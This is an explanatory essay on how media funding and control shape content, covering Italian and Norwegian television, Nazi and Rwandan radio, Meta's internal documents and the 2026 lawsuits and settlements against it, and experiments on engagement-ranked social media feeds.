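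When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did almost one percentage point better in the towns that had received his television channels early, and the advantage lasted for five elections. Most of it came from the very young and the old, who watched the most television. People who had grown up with the channels scored lower as adults on literacy and numeracy tests and took less interest in civic life. Durante and his co-authors argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist message.

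Lower literacy is a harm in itself, unlike a vote for Berlusconi. Because the alternative was a public broadcaster, the study comes close to testing whether commercial television was worse. It cannot separate the effect of advertising from that of Berlusconi's ownership, at least for older viewers, many of whom stayed loyal to his channels and later watched the news on them.

In 2008 Gentzkow and Shapiro reported a more reassuring result for the United States in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*. American stations relied on advertising from the start. Television reached some cities in the 1940s and others years later, partly because the government stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. Gentzkow and Shapiro used 1965 test scores to compare pupils who had grown up with television with those who had not.

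An extra year of television before school age raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. On a test where two-thirds of pupils score between 400 and 600, that is two points. The true effect might have been zero or slightly negative, but the data ruled out a loss of more than about three points for each extra year. The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose mothers had little schooling or whose families did not speak English at home, perhaps because television exposed them to more English.

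The Norwegian economists Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed later found a result closer to the Italian one. Boys in Norwegian towns where cable brought commercial channels went on to score lower on ability tests and were less likely to finish secondary school. The economists suggested that light entertainment had crowded out reading and other activities that exercise the mind.

Businesses that sold advertising supplied the programmes in all three countries, but the children's results differed. The programmes children watched and the activities television replaced seem to have mattered as much as who paid. Nobody could have predicted the results in both Italy and the United States from the incentive alone, which counts against the strongest form of the critics' claim.

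### Radio under political control

German radio is an unusually clean test of political control, because the state controlled the stations and listeners paid a licence fee both before and after the Nazis took power. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's interwar democracy, the government used radio for its own political news. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government used the same stations to broadcast Nazi propaganda.

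In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and two colleagues used the position and power of transmitters to estimate how well each district could receive radio broadcasts. Before 1933, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in districts with better reception. The effect reversed in the campaign for the election of 5 March 1933, five weeks after Hitler took office. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities.

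Since neither the technology nor the source of money changed in those five weeks, the reversal almost certainly came from the change in political control. A licence fee frees a broadcaster from advertisers, but not from a government that appoints its managers. The effect still depended on the audience, as anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired in places with little.

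The Rwandan radio station RTLM was legally a private company, but Hutu extremists close to the president founded it in 1993. It attracted listeners with popular music and lively talk. During the 1994 genocide, militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM's presenters urged listeners to take part and sometimes named people to be killed.

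David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to measure how much the station added to the killing. Rwanda is hilly, so one village could often receive RTLM while another nearby could not. He compared the number of people prosecuted for violence in villages with and without reception, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of participants, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence was indirect, as people in villages with reception drew in others from neighbouring villages.

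Other researchers doubt that the effect was so large. Scott Straus, a political scientist who had interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, argued in 2007 that most of them joined because officials or neighbours recruited them face to face. In 2018 Gordon Danning challenged Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, arguing that a map of radio reception cannot establish the cause of the killing without qualitative evidence from the places it covers. He questioned whether RTLM had contributed meaningfully at all. Villages with good reception may also have differed in other ways, such as how easily militias could reach them. The estimate is therefore much less secure than the German result, where researchers could see the effect of the same transmitters reverse. Even if the estimate is correct, about 90% of the participation had other causes.

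### Comparing the harms

The harm most clearly linked to advertising was that media outlets kept silent about their advertisers' products. A women's magazine funded by subscriptions would have had no cigarette advertising revenue to lose. Commercial television in Italy and Norway may have done a different kind of harm by giving children entertainment in place of something better, but the American results show that this was not inevitable.

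Audience demand explains more of the slant in newspapers, and much of the sensationalism too. The profit motive contributed to both, but owners made money by giving readers what they wanted, and a change from advertising to subscriptions would have left that incentive in place. Only an owner willing to lose readers could have ignored this incentive, and Fox News may show that such an owner will not necessarily move towards the centre.

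Political control led newspapers in nineteenth-century America to suppress stories about corruption, and led radio stations in Germany and Rwanda to incite hatred. The harm from those broadcasts was far worse than anything researchers have traced to advertising, although researchers may have studied only the worst stations.

American newspapers are the case most relevant to the critics' remedy, because advertising there displaced party control, which was worse. Banning newspaper advertising in 1880 to end sensationalism would probably have strengthened the parties' hold on the press. Whether a ban on advertising would help today also depends on who would pay instead.

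However, social media may respond to demand differently from a newspaper. Hearst's editors chose one front page for all readers and had only rough evidence of what had sold it. A feed's software chooses what to show each user and records whether that user clicks, so it can find and exploit tastes that no editor would have noticed.

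## Company records and lawsuits over social media

Outsiders can see what a feed shows people, but not what the company designed its software to optimize for or what its staff learned from the results. Former employees and court cases have made public some company records of both. Most come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021.

### What internal documents can show

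Company records can establish that managers knew a feed made people angrier, which numbers they judged the feed by, and which remedies they turned down. An experiment might establish that the feed had this effect, but not what managers knew or did about it.

According to a complaint that a group of US states filed against Meta in 2023, a 2018 company email put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at about $270. The email shows more directly than any outside study could that Meta had calculated what a teenager was worth to it. But a bicycle maker might make the same calculation about its customers, so the email is evidence of an incentive but not of harm.

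The best-known records came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on political misinformation at Facebook. Before she left in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages from the company's internal network. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US financial regulator. Many of the pages came from colleagues whose job was to find faults in the product, so the collection covers faults more than a random sample of Facebook's files would. It also contains much more staff research than private discussion among executives.

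One slide from 2019 became famous for the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram made it better than worse. Both the slide and the reply rely only on what girls believed about Instagram's effect on them.

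Some striking quotations in the lawsuits come from outside the company's files. DoingItLocal's *Attorney General Tong, Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Sue Meta* (2023) reproduces Connecticut's announcement of its lawsuit, in which the state said one developer had likened Meta's methods to "behavioral cocaine". The phrase comes from a BBC interview with Aza Raskin, who invented the endlessly scrolling page at another company and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Harris.

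The law also affects what lawyers look for. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice therefore "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher" and targeted the design of its products. As a result, the public learns more from trials about features such as autoplay than about what people post, regardless of which does more harm.

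Lawyers may also influence what company records contain. At a trial in August 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, faced questions about documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teenagers' safety. He denied a cover-up, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*.

### Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions"

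In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which drew on Haugen's documents, found another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the service.

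The company gave each kind of response a number of points. A like was worth 1. An emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth 5, as was a reshare without any added text. A substantial comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Further multipliers depended on how closely the people involved were connected. Leaving those aside, a post's score was roughly

Score = expected likes + 5 × expected reactions + 30 × expected substantial comments

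Suppose the software predicts that a photograph of a new baby will get 40 likes and one substantial comment. The photograph scores 70. An attack on a politician that is predicted to get 5 likes, 10 angry faces and 4 substantial comments scores 175, so it ranks higher even though fewer than half as many people are expected to respond to it.

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that when Facebook first gave reactions extra weight, in 2017, an employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

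Later findings supported the warning. Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The documents also include the complaints from European political parties that Harris described. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%, though the team had a reason to blame Facebook rather than itself.

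Staff proposed several remedies, including giving less weight to angry reactions. Facebook cut all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018, and cut the angry face to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

As a second remedy, staff wanted to remove the software's boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did so for political and health content in the spring of 2020, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further. According to an employee's notes of a meeting with him, the company would not launch the wider change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions).

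Facebook replied that any ranking system will have side effects and that it employed teams to reduce them. A spokeswoman said that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg said it was illogical to think the company promoted anger for profit, because advertisers do not want their ads next to angry posts. He also pointed out that Facebook had expected the 2018 change to reduce the time people spent on it.

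His last point about onset is a good one. A company that cared only about this quarter's advertising would not have made a change it expected to reduce viewing time, although a company with a longer view might have done so to keep its users. The notes on reshares are stronger evidence against Facebook, because they show that the company knew about a harm and would adopt the remedy only if it protected the metric it used as a proxy.

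The angry face fits neither account well. Facebook apparently lost no activity when it removed the angry face's weight, yet it took about three years to do so. Managers may have feared losing activity, or perhaps no one powerful inside the company opposed the harm. Haugen's view was close to the careful version of Harris's claim. "No one at Facebook is malevolent," she told the television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2021. "But the incentives are misaligned".

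### The verdict for K.G.M.

Business Standard's *Engagement discontent* credits Haugen with some of the evidence behind the states' 2023 lawsuits. Thousands of families and school districts also sued, and the first of the families' cases reached a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and had developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

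KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the documents the plaintiff's lawyers used. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. One possible answer, from Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, is that the feed is moreish, so people keep scrolling on impulse even when they don't value the experience.

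Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, stressed that K.G.M.'s medical records described abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Both companies had said they would appeal.

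In a negligence verdict, one jury finds, on the evidence it heard, that a company was more likely than not careless and that its carelessness was a *substantial factor* in harming one person. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that contributed more than remotely or trivially to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. Punitive damages in California also require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury that awarded them must have thought the companies did something worse than make a mistake.

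The verdict does not show how many other people the apps have harmed. A jury could rightly find for a seriously hurt teenager whether Instagram hurt one in 1,000 and did the rest some good, or hurt one in five. Only studies of large groups of users can tell these possibilities apart. The jury also did not have to decide whether an app funded by subscriptions would have hurt K.G.M. less, so the verdict is about the design of the apps and only indirectly about the business model.

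None of the next few test cases reached a verdict. All the companies settled the first school district's case in May. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with another plaintiff, R.K.C., who then dropped the claims against Meta. At the end of October Meta settled with two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., which left Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech's MDL Settlement* (2026), the next school district case in federal court is due in January 2027.

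Companies have the most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, and plaintiffs may drop weak ones, so a single verdict out of several test cases is a poor guide to how the thousands of others would end.

### New Mexico and the other states

New Mexico sued Meta over child safety in 2023. On 24 March 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, and penalties of $5,000 each brought the total to $375 million. The state had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*.

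After a second phase of the trial, a judge ruled in August that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The judge also capped use at 90 hours a month for users under 18 and required warnings on the platforms, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal. Much of the case concerned adults who used the platforms to prey on children, a harm that has several causes besides the pursuit of engagement.

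In the largest child-safety case, four states went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August, after a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's attempt to use Section 230 to stop them. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the total as "up to $17 billion" over ten years.

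Other reports give totals from $16.7 billion to more than $18 billion because they count different payments. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) added up the payments in the agreement. The main payments to the states come to at most $16.68 billion, and legal costs and an older privacy dispute bring the total to $17.2 billion. Meta's total is higher, probably because it includes Texas, which announced a separate deal for "over $1 billion", according to ESG Dive.

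Meta pays about $5 billion of the money only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and the richest of them also pay.

The changes apply to users under 18 in the participating states:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or, by default, during school hours
- no counts of likes and reactions by default, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
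- the option of a feed that shows only accounts they follow, in order of time
- an independent auditor, who reports to the states

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. New Mexico and Florida stayed out.

Meta still sells young people's attention, as the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects, but the two-hour limit reduces how much of it Meta can sell. The old incentive is likely to affect how Meta uses the exceptions. For example, videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit, so Meta now has a reason to offer teenagers more long videos. The agreement's drafters seem to have expected this, because they denied the exception to videos padded to reach that length and barred Meta from recommending long videos to teenagers who have just reached the limit.

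The conditional terms address competition. If the other companies join, the limit falls to one hour a day on each app and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". The argument suits Meta, which would like its rivals to face the same restrictions, but it is plausible. If so, some of the harm would continue even if Meta behaved perfectly, and an industry-wide rule would prevent more of it than a case against one company.

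The settlement also creates a foundation to which Meta will give data from users who consent. This partly addresses Harris's complaint about the lack of data.

### The $25 billion privacy penalty

New Mexico's other case against Meta is about privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz and used it to target voters in 2016. On 25 September 2026 a jury found that Meta and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements about privacy and how the company policed posts.

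The jury multiplied the misleading statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them, and counted more than 43 million violations. The law allowed a penalty of up to $5,000 for each, or over $219 billion in total. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $12,000 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion and said it would appeal. In CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, legal experts doubt that a court should count people who may never have seen the statements.

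This penalty is the largest, but it provides the least evidence about whether engagement-based feeds do harm. It punishes Meta for misleading the public, and Meta's lawyer said the jury never found that anyone in New Mexico had heard the statements or been harmed by them (Boston 25 News).

### Do the penalties change Meta's incentives?

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement in landmark social media trial*. Meta's net profit was about $60 billion, after a one-off tax charge of about $16 billion, according to its annual results.

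| Case | Meta pays | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of 2025 net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | $4.2 million | 0.002% | 0.007% |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| States' settlement, including Texas | up to $18.59 billion | 9% | 31% |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 12% | 41% |

Meta earned its share of K.G.M.'s award in about 11 minutes of 2025. The four sums together equal about nine months of Meta's profit, if no court reduces them and Meta's rivals trigger the conditional payments. Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, with each year's payments totaling no more than about 3% of its 2025 profit. It recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026 and still made a net profit of $9.86 billion that quarter (Meta, 2026).

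Instagram's earnings from American minors are a better comparison than Meta's total profit, most of which comes from adults and from other countries. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2023 that Instagram had earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. They simulated the figure from public surveys because Meta does not publish it. A settlement of up to $1.9 billion a year looks much more serious next to that estimate.

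But the size of a payment matters less to future conduct than whether the payment depends on that conduct. Unlike Pigou's tax, the guaranteed part of Meta's settlement stays the same whether teenagers spend ten minutes a day on Instagram or two hours, so it gives Meta no new reason to prefer ten minutes. The design rules and the auditor who checks them will probably change Meta's conduct more.

Future lawsuits could change Meta's incentives too. Unlike the chemical plant with $100 million, Meta can afford to pay, so the main obstacle is proof. KIOS counted about 2,000 lawsuits tied to K.G.M.'s. If Meta lost every one on the same terms, it would owe $8.4 billion, or 14% of its 2025 profit. There are about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17. If one in 1,000 of them could win as much from Meta as K.G.M. did, Meta would owe about $88 billion, more than a year's profit. That would give it a very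 strong reason to redesign the apps.

New Mexico's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion in the privacy case, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty moved its share price. After the judge announced a penalty of $25 billion, the shares were trading 2% higher. Investors may have expected a larger penalty or a successful appeal, and Meta was about to publish its quarterly results, so the rise does not prove that the penalty was too small. An analyst in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) thought the penalty was unlikely to affect the company's value much, because the stock market valued Meta at nearly $2 trillion.

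Trials also threaten companies with publicity. Meta signed the settlement with the states on the day Mosseri began to testify and before Zuckerberg had to. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, so Mosseri's testimony cannot be the only reason they settled. But The Straits Times points out that settling early spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view. The families and states get money and safer settings sooner, but the public may never see the records that would show what the companies knew.

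## Experiments on feeds and advertising revenue

Critics of social media argue that advertising leads platforms to rank posts by engagement, which leads to hostile posts and angrier users. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately by changing people's feeds, and a few have studied the effects of changes in advertising revenue.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing side was associated with 67% higher odds that a post would be shared. This correlation does not show how much the ranking software contributed, since people might share such posts just as often if they saw them in chronological order.

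In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how Twitter's software changed what users saw. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the software would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

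The tweets the software chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological selection, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the software's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. The software's tweets were also more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). But they made readers slightly happier as well as angrier, so the software was promoting strong feelings in general.

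Milli and her co-authors also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the software's choices (by 0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the latest political tweets from accounts they followed (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what users said they wanted from tweets in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

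The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less hostile, but nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A company that gave subscribers what they asked for might please them and still encourage their contempt for the other side, like feed C in the earlier example. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to include.

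Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that arguing is why software that learns from users' behaviour gives them political posts they don't want. They asked 715 American users of X (Twitter until July 2023) about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values tended to match those in posts from the accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. But the correlation with the values that X's software promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a slight match.

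People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. Replies made up only about 7% of responses, but X's software has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who keeps arguing with posts she hates may therefore be causing the software to show her more of them. This explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested in an experiment, and Epstein and colleagues had usable records of responses from only 149 people.

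Engagement ranking can promote outrage even when nobody profits from it. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady led on Bluesky, a service similar to X that had no advertising at the time. His team built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third reduced the influence of people who posted constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

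The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, although they did not post, like or share differently. Brady's team earned nothing from the outrage, so a bad proxy was enough to produce it, as Kleinberg and his co-authors' model implies.

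### Whether the feed changes its readers

A feed full of angry posts may not change its readers' opinions. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a study, conducted with Meta during the 2020 election, of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some kept the usual ranked feed, while others saw the newest posts first. After three months, the two groups did not differ measurably in political knowledge, opinions on issues or dislike of the other party.

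The chronological feed contained less uncivil content than the ranked feed on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both services. Any benefit from less uncivil content may have cancelled out harm from the other two changes.

Meta had also introduced dozens of emergency measures around the election to make misinformation less visible. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that these measures overlapped with the experiment. They found that the share of untrustworthy news people saw on Facebook had dropped while the measures were in force. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less untrustworthy news than usual, and could have missed harm that the normal ranked feed does. Guess and his co-authors stood by their findings, which remain good evidence about those three months.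 The measures also show that Meta could reduce untrustworthy news in its feed while still selling advertisements, and that it treated this as temporary.

A later experiment suggests another reason why switching off a ranked feed might have no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds, which switched ranking on for some people and off for others.

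Switching on the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also seven percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back.

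The likely reason is that the ranked feed had introduced people to new accounts. Of those who switched to it, 12% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. People who switched the ranking off kept following the accounts they had found, so they still saw those accounts' posts. The same thing may have happened at Meta. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and only about 1,200 of the participants had started with one.

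Neither switch affected people's wellbeing or how much they disliked the other party. X's software therefore changed some opinions without causing the increase in hostility that critics of engagement ranking would expect.

It is also unclear whether the shift to the right had a commercial cause. X's software favoured conservative posts over liberal ones and showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did. Elon Musk, who had bought the company in 2022, might have wanted this for political reasons. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before he owned it. That fits an engagement-based explanation better, but it doesn't rule out a political motive for the 2023 ranking.

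Two other experiments were a more direct test because they changed how much hostile or constructive content people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. They used a language model to identify political posts that showed, for example, contempt for the other party or support for political violence. A browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

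On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In the United States, a change of this size has usually taken about three years. But the margin of error was wide, and the increase in warmth could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt about five points less angry on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about five points angrier. These differences had disappeared by the day after the experiment.

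The effect on people's feelings towards the other party may last longer if the feed stays changed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months, using Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One ranking favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. Another added news from 95 credible outlets. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The rankings had no measurable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

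The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. The researchers expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because people would then have less reason to write divisive posts, but no experiment has tested this.

### Whether hostility pays the platform

A company has a financial reason to keep hostile posts in a feed only if removing them would lose it money. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this with a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and wrote less toxic content. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious without making them better off, much like the car crash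 in Harris's example.

Other experiments found smaller or mixed effects.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | Less time and fewer advertisements seen |
| Guess and colleagues | Replaced ranking with newest first on Facebook and Instagram | Much less time and activity |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switched X's ranking on | Engagement up by 0.14 standard deviations |
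| Piccardi and colleagues | Moved hostile political posts down on X | No statistically significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Promoted or added constructive content | Facebook down 22 seconds a day, Reddit down 12, X up 19 |

Ranking posts by engagement earns more advertising revenue than showing the newest first. The extra revenue may not come from hostile posts, because a ranked feed also shows more jokes, football and baby photographs. On X, the ranked feed showed 21% more posts from entertainment accounts than the chronological feed.

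The evidence on hostility alone is weaker. In the 2024 version of Piccardi's study, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. After *Science* published the study in 2025, ScienceBlog reported that people with the less hostile feed spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but responded to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. So any cost to X seems to have been small. Hiding toxic posts may cost a platform more than moving them down the feed, because it leaves people with less to read.

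By a rough calculation, the lost revenue may be small. The participants in Stray's experiment spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, or about two and a quarter hours a year. If Facebook earns 30 cents an hour from an American user, in line with Wiblin's estimate, it would lose about 68 cents per user a year. Across 200 million American users, that is about $135 million a year, or less than 0.1% of Meta's revenue in 2025. Phones would add to the loss, but even a loss ten times as large would be less than 1% of revenue.

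A company might still refuse to accept a loss of that size, especially if its managers earn bonuses for raising engagement. But judging by that figure, a modest tax or a credible threat of liability could outweigh what Facebook gains by using its present ranking instead of these alternatives.

These experiments also measured time or activity rather than the price of advertisements, and a feed can hold people's attention but be worth less to advertisers. Events at Twitter give some support to Zuckerberg's argument that advertisers dislike angry content. Many large advertisers left after Musk bought the company and loosened its rules on what people could post, and in July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. However, doubts about the company's future and Musk's own behaviour may have driven some of them away.

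It is also uncertain whether people are happier with a less hostile feed. On Bluesky, after the election, people with Brady's third feed enjoyed the service more than people with the engagement feed. In Stray's larger experiment, people with the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Under the test suggested by Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, the Bluesky result is evidence against engagement as a proxy for satisfaction, while Stray's result is some evidence for it. The alternative feeds differed in many ways, so neither result settles the question.

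### When writers share the advertising revenue

The feed experiments did not change how the platforms were funded. Monic Sun and Feng Zhu came closer to testing advertising itself in a study published in 2013. In September 2007 a large Chinese website offered some of its bloggers half the revenue from advertisements on their blogs. Sun and Zhu used 4.4 million posts to compare the bloggers who joined with those who did not.

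After bloggers joined the ad-revenue-sharing program, the share of their posts on popular subjects rose by about 13 percentage points relative to bloggers who didn't join, as critics of advertising would expect. About half of the increase came from posts on the stock market, celebrities and sex. But the quality of the posts also rose by Sun and Zhu's measures, perhaps because bloggers who were earning money took more trouble. Bloggers chose whether to join, so some of those who did might have become more commercial anyway.

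Anna Kerkhof found the opposite effect on YouTube, where being able to add more advertising breaks made YouTubers about 20 percentage points less likely to copy popular content. The site allowed several breaks only in videos at least ten minutes long, and in 2015 it made this option easier to use. Channels already making videos of nearly ten minutes only had to add a minute or two, so they could take advantage of the change more easily than channels with very short videos. Kerkhof used this difference to estimate the effect of advertising across about a million videos.

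The two results are compatible because the bloggers and the YouTubers earned more in different ways. The bloggers earned more by attracting more readers, so they had a reason to write about celebrities. The YouTubers could earn more by interrupting each viewer more often, which viewers dislike. Someone watching one of 50 similar videos about a new phone can switch to another at the first ad break, but someone watching the only good video about repairing harpsichords will probably put up with the ads.

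Predicting what a business will publish therefore requires knowing how its advertisers pay and how easily its audience can leave, as well as whether it sells advertising. Neither study measured outrage or polarization, so the studies support the critics' claim that advertising changes content, but not the more specific claim that it makes content angrier.

### Polarization without a recommendation algorithm

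Engagement ranking cannot be the whole cause of polarised networks if they form even without software that personalises what people see. In 2025 Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, of the University of Amsterdam, simulated a simple social network with 500 users. A language model played each user, with a personality based on answers to an American election survey. Users could write posts, repost them and follow one another. The network had no advertisers and no software to predict what would engage each user.

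It still developed three familiar problems. Users mostly followed others who shared their politics, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan users had more influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and a ranking that favoured posts likely to bridge political divisions. Most helped only a little, and some made another problem worse. The chronological feed, for example, spread attention more evenly but made extreme posts more prominent.

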